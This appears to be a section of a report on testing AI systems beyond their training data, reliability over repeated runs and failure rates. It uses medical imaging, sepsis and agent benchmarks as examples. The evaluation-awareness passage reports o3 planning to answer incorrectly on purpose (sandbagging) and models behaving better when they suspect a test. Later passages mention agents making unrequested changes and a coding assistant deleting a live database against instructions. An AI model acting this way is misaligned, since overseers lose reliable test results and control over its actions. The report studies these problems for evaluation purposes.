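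Tests of performance beyond the training data are rare, at least in the research literature. In *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney failure care, 22 of 83 studies of learning-based systems tested a model on separately collected data. None reported a prospective clinical test as part of its main design.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A tool retrained on the same data can get the same test score but perform differently under new conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point for the last stage of training. They tested the versions on 3,712 ordinary images and on 287 from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the unfamiliar camera, and sample size didn't easily explain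 the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

The effect was larger for everyday photographs. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs did not usefully predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

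D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The data don't determine which features a model relies on, so this depends on arbitrary choices made in training. The problem is different when a shortcut improves the score on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained for the best score on those images would have learned to use the ink, so retraining on them would not have helped. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the equally good models may lack a fault that others have. A developer can look for them by training several models and comparing them under shifted conditions, and choosing one need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

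The evidence is uneven. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the differences between versions were mostly small enough to be due to chance, except for one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. The models are also old and small by current standards, but the argument applies to models of any size, as long as there are several ways to fit the same data. For the hospital, this means a retrained version 3.3 needs its own test under new conditions, even if the company reports an identical score.

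### Restricting use to tested conditions

Testing more conditions helps only up to a point. If images differ in six respects with four possibilities each, there are 4,096 combinations, and a test with 100 ill patients per combination would need 409,600 ill patients. Even that test would cover only the differences its designers had listed. A new virus might produce a kind of pneumonia that no panel has seen. Castro and colleagues note that performance is not guaranteed under kinds of variation missing from the training data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

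Developers of automated driving limit each system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it is designed, such as particular areas, roads, weather and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this domain as part of the safety claim, so extending the claim beyond the domain takes new evidence. Comparisons between systems are misleading if they ignore the domain. California has published how often companies' self-driving test vehicles disengaged, but each company could choose its own routes and environments, so a company may have a low rate only because it chose easy roads.

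The hospital could do the same and use the tool only on fixed-scanner images. The tool's expected accuracy would rise from 80% to 92%, but 60% of the images would again be read in order of arrival. Those probably include many images from the sickest patients, so the restriction would lose much of the tool's benefit. The hospital might accept this for a few months while it collects enough portable images for a proper test.

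A restriction also has to be enforceable. Software can read the scanner's model from the image file and refuse images from unlisted machines, but the file doesn't show whether a new virus is circulating or a technician has started positioning patients differently. An operational design domain therefore prevents uses known to be untested, but it offers little protection against changes nobody notices.

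### When the training data are unknown

A medical imaging company can list the hospitals that supplied its training images. Buyers of language models rarely get comparable information, because developers often describe their training text only in general terms. Outsiders therefore usually can't establish that a test question is unlike anything in the training data, and a question that seems new may already have appeared there, a problem known as contamination.

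Testers can use unpublished data, like the data NIST collects for AITE, or material newer than the model, such as court decisions published after its training ended. The newer material goes out of date when the next model appears. A recent problem also isn't necessarily a new kind of problem, since last month's dismissal case may closely resemble a hundred earlier ones.

A tester can also alter a question and predict how the answer should change. If the tester changes the length of service in a question about a dismissed employee's notice, a model that has memorised the original answer will get the new one wrong. D'Amour and colleagues used matched sentences to look for gender stereotypes in BERT, an early language model. They compared how similar the model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". Neither test requires knowing what is in the training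 data.

Testers can also compare the test cases with the cases in use, without considering the training data. The weight w(x) above depends only on these two sets of cases, so in principle it works for language models. Guerdan and colleagues estimate a ratio of this kind for conversations and the people who rate them, after converting the text into numerical summaries. But text varies in so many ways that few test conversations closely resemble any particular real one, so a handful can get very large weights and dominate the result. The Ontario lawyers can avoid this by drawing a random sample of their own recent requests and having colleagues grade the answers. This would take some billable hours, but it would measure performance on their actual work, whether or not the model had seen anything like it in training.

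## What tests beyond the training data have found

Most published tests on new data find that AI systems do worse than they did on data like their training data. The drop can be negligible, or it can leave a system doing no better than chance, and researchers disagree about how well the original score predicts the size of the drop. Many of the most informative experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used models that are small by current standards, but their designs are still useful because they separate causes that a single accuracy figure combines.

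### Rebuilding a test set

ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 are benchmarks of photographs that a classifier has to sort into categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to label them using the original instructions.

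Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the drops on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. The drops were too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Newer models tended to lose less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 more points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, since the newest models would then have lost the most.

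Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost recovered their original scores. So a change in how people select images can lower a classifier's score by ten points, even when they are trying not to change anything. The company's 90% score for its X-ray tool could be just as sensitive to who chose the images.

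### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the differences arise from ordinary use. Five of them show the range of tasks:

| Task | What differs in the test | Familiar data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals in photographs (F1, averaged over species) | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
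| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Fields on another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predicting function and class names in code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These figures don't show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They left out several with real shifts but little or no drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations.

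Accuracy can also drop because the new cases are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new fields, and tested both models on those fields. The second model got 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounted for the 13.7-point difference. The tumour comparison lacks this control. Its 93.2% comes from slides at the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap could be due to harder slides at the new hospital.

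The control changed the conclusion for one of the excluded datasets, where the task was to predict whether pedestrians stopped by the New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training models on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made some of the records noisier. A hospital that gets poor results from its X-ray tool should likewise find out whether a locally trained tool would do better before concluding that its scanners are the cause.

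Training methods designed to cope with shifts mostly did not help. On the tumour slides, three such methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, below the 70.3% from ordinary training. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where giving more weight to a neglected group raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Shifts can also compound. In the satellite images, the differences between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years, so separate tests of a new place and a new period could both have missed them.

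### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, argue that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and new data. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

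Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images and 98.4% on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

If this pattern held everywhere, a hospital could safely buy the tool with the best score on familiar data. It still wouldn't know how accurate the tool would be in a new setting, because a and b differ from one shift to the next, and finding them takes labelled cases from that setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tries to avoid the labelling by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. But the method relies on a strong linear pattern, and Miller and colleagues found important exceptions.

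The tumour slides were the worst exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Training on artificially altered images reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some models evidently handled the differences much better than others.

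D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models had behaved similarly, but the problem is not universal. Across eight of the ten WILDS datasets, results varied between training runs by an average of 2.6 points on new data and 2.0 on familiar data, which Koh and colleagues consider comparable. They suggest that training on several sources and choosing models by their performance on a separate set of unfamiliar data may have helped.

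*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data are noisy and include irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Suppose one X-ray tool uses the scanner's corner mark and scores 93% at the company's hospitals but 70% elsewhere, while another ignores the mark and scores 90% and 85% respectively. A buyer elsewhere who compared only the company's figures would choose the first tool, even though the second would be more accurate there.

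Miller and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely their pattern applies. It seems a reasonable default for choosing between classifiers of everyday photographs, but it is a poor basis for buying medical software, because the kinds of differences between hospitals that broke the pattern are common.

### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUROC.

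| Training data | New patients from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each source separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled figure of 0.931 was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did, so it is not evidence that more varied training data helped. Most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and most without it came from NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network trained to recognise an image's source was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places.

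To check whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers drew new training samples with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each source. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on its own test images but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. An evaluator who reported only the combined AUROC would have missed the problem.

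Zech and colleagues report that performance was significantly worse outside the training source in three of five comparisons. The other two tested networks trained on a single source on images from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so a real loss could easily go undetected. The labelling methods also differed. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai diagnoses from radiology reports, while people labelled the Indiana images by hand from the reports.

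A model's performance can fall even on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognise covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose images extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

### Two versions of a sepsis model

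Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted it.

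Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. According to the study's abstract, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at the alert threshold the researchers examined. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis.

The gap came not only from differences between patients but also from how sepsis was defined and timed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the model for alerts that came after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's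 analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

The Michigan definition is closer to what a hospital needs from an early warning, because a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics gains little from an alert. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7%, whom clinicians had not treated in time. Results also varied between hospitals. Michigan's AUROC was 0.63, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

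Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
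| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so the large drop found in 2021 has disappeared, at least by this measure. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. However, each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The result supports local adjustment followed by local testing, and the researchers say they cannot judge how the model would perform without the adjustment.

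A hospital can't copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The vendor's default threshold had the same weakness in Rudolph and colleagues' Munich study.

The study's exclusions matter even more. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, they made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The results for individual alerts are also less favourable than the table suggests. Depending on the site, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one that preceded sepsis within four hours.

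Clinicians at all four sites could see the new model's alerts, and the alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that later counted as evidence of sepsis. That would make the model look better than it is. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that this effect was small.

### A retinopathy system in Thai clinics

A system can remain accurate in a new setting and still work badly there. In Thai clinics, Google tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of the clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system rejected photographs below a certain quality to avoid making diagnoses from them. It rejected more than a fifth, according to *Google's medical AI was super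 accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share rejected.

Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the images. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. When the system worked, patients got results sooner than before, when they had waited a week or two for an eye doctor to review a batch of photographs.

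*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, found no significant difference in accuracy between a deep-learning system and retina specialists (p = 0.17). Of the system's positive results, 79.2% were correct, compared with 75.6% of the specialists'.

Accuracy on accepted images is therefore only part of the result. Suppose a system finds 90% of the disease cases in the photographs it accepts but rejects 20% of all photographs. If disease is equally common among the rejected photographs, the system finds 72% of all cases on the day they are taken. An evaluator who reports only the 90% leaves out patients, as does one who excludes sepsis patients without a blood count. The team running a prospective test should count unusable inputs and record what happens to those patients.

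### Coding benchmarks and acceptable code

For AI agents that write software, the comparable question is whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues, in which the people who maintain the software projects would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. If that share applied to an agent that passes 80% of the tasks, the agent would produce acceptable code for about 40%.

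That calculation usefully corrects the headline score, but it does not measure how much worse the agent is than a programmer. Maintainers also reject code from people, so a fair comparison needs the acceptance rate for human solutions to the same tasks. Programmers can usually revise a rejected change after getting comments, and an agent might do so as well. The drop in score also comes more from the scoring method than from unfamiliar data, because automatic tests do not check whether a program that behaves correctly is easy to read or maintain.

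Testing on new problems addresses a different weakness, contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in the training data. Recht and colleagues found evidence that years of reusing a test did little harm, but their image classifiers had trained on photographs separate from the test set, so this doesn't rule out contamination in language models.

A model may score lower on new problems because it memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Comparing it with an older model can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 70% on problems published before its training ended and 55% on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before anyone published either set, scores 50% and 46%. It can't have memorised any of the problems, so its drop suggests that the later ones are about 4 points harder. Memorisation could then explain the remaining 11 points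 or so of the newer model's drop. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which Miller and colleagues' curved relationship gives some reason to doubt.

Benchmarks can also understate what an agent will do in use. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that agents attempting cyberattacks keep improving as testers let them process more text, over several orders of magnitude. A test that allows little text would then be a poor guide to what an agent can do for a user who allows far more. Supplying a missing tool has often raised scores by more than 10%. Benchmarks overstate what an agent will do when an obstacle that has little effect on the average score blocks real work. For example, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) can stop a web-browsing agent that has improved in every other respect.

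### When a model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a tool that reads X-rays, may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test can contain clues that it is a test, such as invented company names or unusually neat files. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability threatens external validity if it leads the model to behave differently from how it would in use.

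Kirgis and colleagues give an example from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, then added, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Deliberate underperformance like this is called sandbagging, and it makes a model look less capable than it is. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its final answer was the same as one from a model that had never considered underperforming, so the difference was visible only in the log. These examples show that a model can respond to being assessed, but not how often this happens.

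In a safety test, the likelier distortion is that the model behaves better than usual. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model believes that it is being tested, and f the share of real tasks in which it mistakenly believes this. Let v be its rate of violations when it suspects a test, and u the rate when it does not. If those two rates are otherwise the same in testing and use, then

rate in use − rate in the test = (r − f) · (u − v).

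Suppose a model breaks a company's rules in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in 4.6% of test runs and 9.1% of real tasks. Evaluation awareness doesn't bias the test result if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour.

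An evaluator can therefore reduce the bias by making tests resemble real work, ideally by building them from past requests. To estimate r, the evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this will miss cases where the model detects a possible test but doesn't mention it. Discarding the runs with such remarks and reporting the rest can mislead, because the remaining runs may involve different kinds of tasks. A better check is to run the same tasks with and without an obvious clue that they are tests, and compare the behaviour. If the behaviour differs, the violation rate from ordinary tests is probably too low. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

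## Measuring reliability over repeated runs and over time

An AI agent can complete a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon, even if nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the tools. A test that tries each task once can't detect this inconsistency. Average accuracy over repeated runs doesn't reveal it either, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs might fail occasionally at any task or always fail at the same tenth of its tasks.

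### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

To tell such agents apart, evaluators run each task several times. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Here are three invented agents with the same accuracy:

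| Agent | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds at half the tasks, and 80% of the time at the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds at nine tasks in ten, and never at the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A programmer who can easily check eight attempts at a bug fix and keep one that works should look at pass@8, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An airline whose agent gets the same kind of refund request every day needs pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed. The choice matters a great deal for weak agents. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time at every task has a pass@8 of 94% and a pass^8 below 0.01%.

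Both measures come from repeating the same task. If the airline instead sends eight requests picked at random from all the tasks, each of the three agents has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Average accuracy is therefore enough to predict results on a stream of unrelated jobs, but not for a customer who depends on one particular job.

Estimating pass^k takes some care. Suppose an evaluator runs a task ten times, and its true success rate is 90%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power would give about 55% on average, which is well above the correct 43%. The evaluator should instead count what share of all possible sets of eight runs contains only successes. With c successes in n runs, this is

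estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate is right on average but very rough for a single task: nine successes in ten give 20%, and ten in ten give 100%.

A model's average accuracy can't be calculated from its pass^k alone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test on all five attempts. Its average accuracy would be about 91% if every question were equally hard for it, but 62.5% if it failed every attempt at the remaining questions.

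### Repeating, rewording and changing the settings

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. With p̂ as the share of a task's runs that succeed, they define

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. With unlimited runs, the three agents in the table would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1. With only five runs per task, the scores are somewhat too high, because a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

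Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most probable next word, but this does not make an agent fully repeatable. Server load affects how the computer groups its calculations, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word. In a long task, one different word early on can lead to different actions later. Evaluators should record the agent's actions and costs as well as its results, because two runs can reach the same result in different ways. An auditor may need the same steps each time, while someone using an agent for creative work may prefer variety.

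Users also word the same request differently. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each instruction. They divided the agent's accuracy on these versions by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the ratio at 1. This ratio can miss changes in individual results when they cancel out. If an agent handles 80 of 100 requests correctly, and rewording makes it fail on ten of those and succeed on ten others, the ratio is still 1 although 20 results have changed.

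Some results would have changed without any rewording. Two identical runs of the first agent in the table would differ on 18% of tasks, since 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. An evaluator can attribute changes to the wording only if there are clearly more of them than between identical runs. Someone also has to check that the new wording describes the same task.

The same procedure works for changed settings. Rabanser and colleagues renamed and reordered data fields, changed date formats, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. A company testing its agent should try the changes it expects to make, such as a new version of its customer database.

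### Failures that cluster

Failures that vary from run to run are easier to correct than failures that recur on the same tasks. If an agent's failures are independent across runs, a company can run each task three times and take the majority answer, which raises a 90% success rate to 97.2%. If the agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, voting leaves the rate at 90%, and customers who need those tasks keep getting wrong answers.

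The timing of failures also matters. A team that can correct five failures a day will cope with 52 a year if they come one a week. If all 52 come on the same day, 47 customers have to wait, or are harmed before anyone notices.

An average failure rate can hide failures that are concentrated in one setting. In Im's customer-service experiment, agents working without a second model to check them made a change the task did not call for in 11.1% of episodes. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop, so the average would understate the risk for the airline and overstate it for the shop.

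Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser's team submitted, argues instead that developers can fix a known set of failing tasks or keep the agent away from it, but can't do either when the agent fails at different tasks each time. This is a good argument once somebody has found the cluster of failures. The airline could then send all cancellations to its staff, for example. Until then, the cluster does more harm than scattered failures would, because retries don't help and the failures affect one group. A company can find the cluster by repeating runs and breaking down the results by type of request.

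### Has reliability risen with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring dimensions. They turned these into twelve measures for AI agents.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same result, steps and cost when the agent repeats a task | Five runs of every task |
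| Robustness | Same performance when the wording, data format or tools change | Rewordings, altered formats and failing tools |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the results | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Few broken rules, and little harm from those it breaks | A model judge read the logs |

They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require an assistant to search the web and work with files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

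Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy improved considerably. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

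Surprisingly, most agents were robust to tool failures and changes in data format, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the instruction. The newest models generally handled rephrasing somewhat better.

Recent models are more predictable in one respect, because their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not get better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had completed correctly, and some of the newest got worse. A company that wants an agent to pass difficult cases to a person needs the agent's confidence to differ between correct and incorrect work. An agent that reports the same confidence on every task can be well calibrated without showing which tasks to check.

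The finding that reliability lags behind capability depends partly on how reliability is defined. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task keeps the same outcome consistency, 0.64, because its results vary equally from run to run at both rates. Its pass^5, the chance that it succeeds on all five runs, rises from almost zero to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures this way to keep reliability separate from accuracy, which is useful for diagnosing an agent, but pass^k is more relevant to a buyer who wants the work done.

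The evidence is also narrow. It covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. Errors in a benchmark especially distort predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Nearly every agent's predictability looked worse when the researchers used all 50 airline tasks instead of the 26 sound ones.

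### Failure rates over time

The Princeton measures repeat tasks but don't follow a system over a period, which the ISO definition of reliability also requires. The standard engineering model for this uses a failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour. If λ is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

Suppose the software that sorts the hospital's X-ray queue stalls once every 1,000 hours on average. The probability that it runs without stalling is 97.6% for a day, 85% for a week and 49% for a 30-day month. It is only 37% for 1,000 hours, even though that is the average time between failures.

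A constant rate means that a system that has run for a month without trouble is as likely to stall in the next hour as it was on its first day. Machines often don't have a constant rate, because faulty parts fail early and old parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but its failure rate can jump after an update or rise when the system is busy. If all the stalls occur in the busiest tenth of hours, the rate in those hours is ten times the average, or one per 100 hours. The chance of getting through a busy 12-hour shift without a stall is then 89%, compared with 98.8% at the average rate.

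Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Under the hospital's claim, the X-ray tool can miss up to one in ten patients with pneumonia, so missing 15% of them in a quarter counts as a failure, but missing a single patient does not.

### How many trials without a failure

For a system that handles separate cases, the evaluator can count trials instead of hours. The 3/n rule for tests without errors applies here too. It comes from the probability (1 − p)ⁿ that a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

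(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials without a single failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The evaluator has to decide before the test how many failures to allow, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad system several chances to pass.

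A good system can also fail this test. One that fails only once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a much better system or a longer test that allows a few failures.

Repeated runs of one task form a cluster, so six runs of each of 500 tasks may provide little more information than 500 independent trials. The τ-bench part of the Princeton study has the same limitation, with five runs of each of 26 tasks, or 130 runs per agent. If an agent had no severe failures in those runs, its true rate of severe failure could be as high as 2.3% if the runs were independent, or 10.9% if the outcome depended only on the task.

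### Rare and severe failures

These numbers make it hard to rule out disasters by testing. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. If an agent handles a million requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 such events, so even 3,000 trials without a failure would provide little reassurance.

Other industries have much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite a limit of 1 in 100,000 for dangerous failures in the strictest class of industrial safety systems. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. For aircraft, they cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers therefore also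 analyse how each part could fail and with what consequences. This is harder for a language model, which does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates.

An evaluator can reduce the number of trials by testing the situations where a severe failure is possible. Suppose an agent can lose a lot of money only when a customer asks for a refund against policy, and that 1 request in 100 is of this kind. Then

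P(severe failure) = P(forbidden request) · P(agent pays | forbidden request).

About 300 forbidden requests without a wrong payment would show that the second factor is below 1%, and therefore that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing the same limit on the overall rate with ordinary requests would take about 30,000 trials. But the calculation assumes that severe failures have no other cause, so an agent that could also delete customer records would need a separate test for that.

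Limiting the damage an agent can do is often easier than proving it will never fail. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200 without a person's approval, the company has to test that limit, but it doesn't have to prove that the agent would never issue a larger refund. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

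### How long a task an agent can complete

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, which it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

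METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result.
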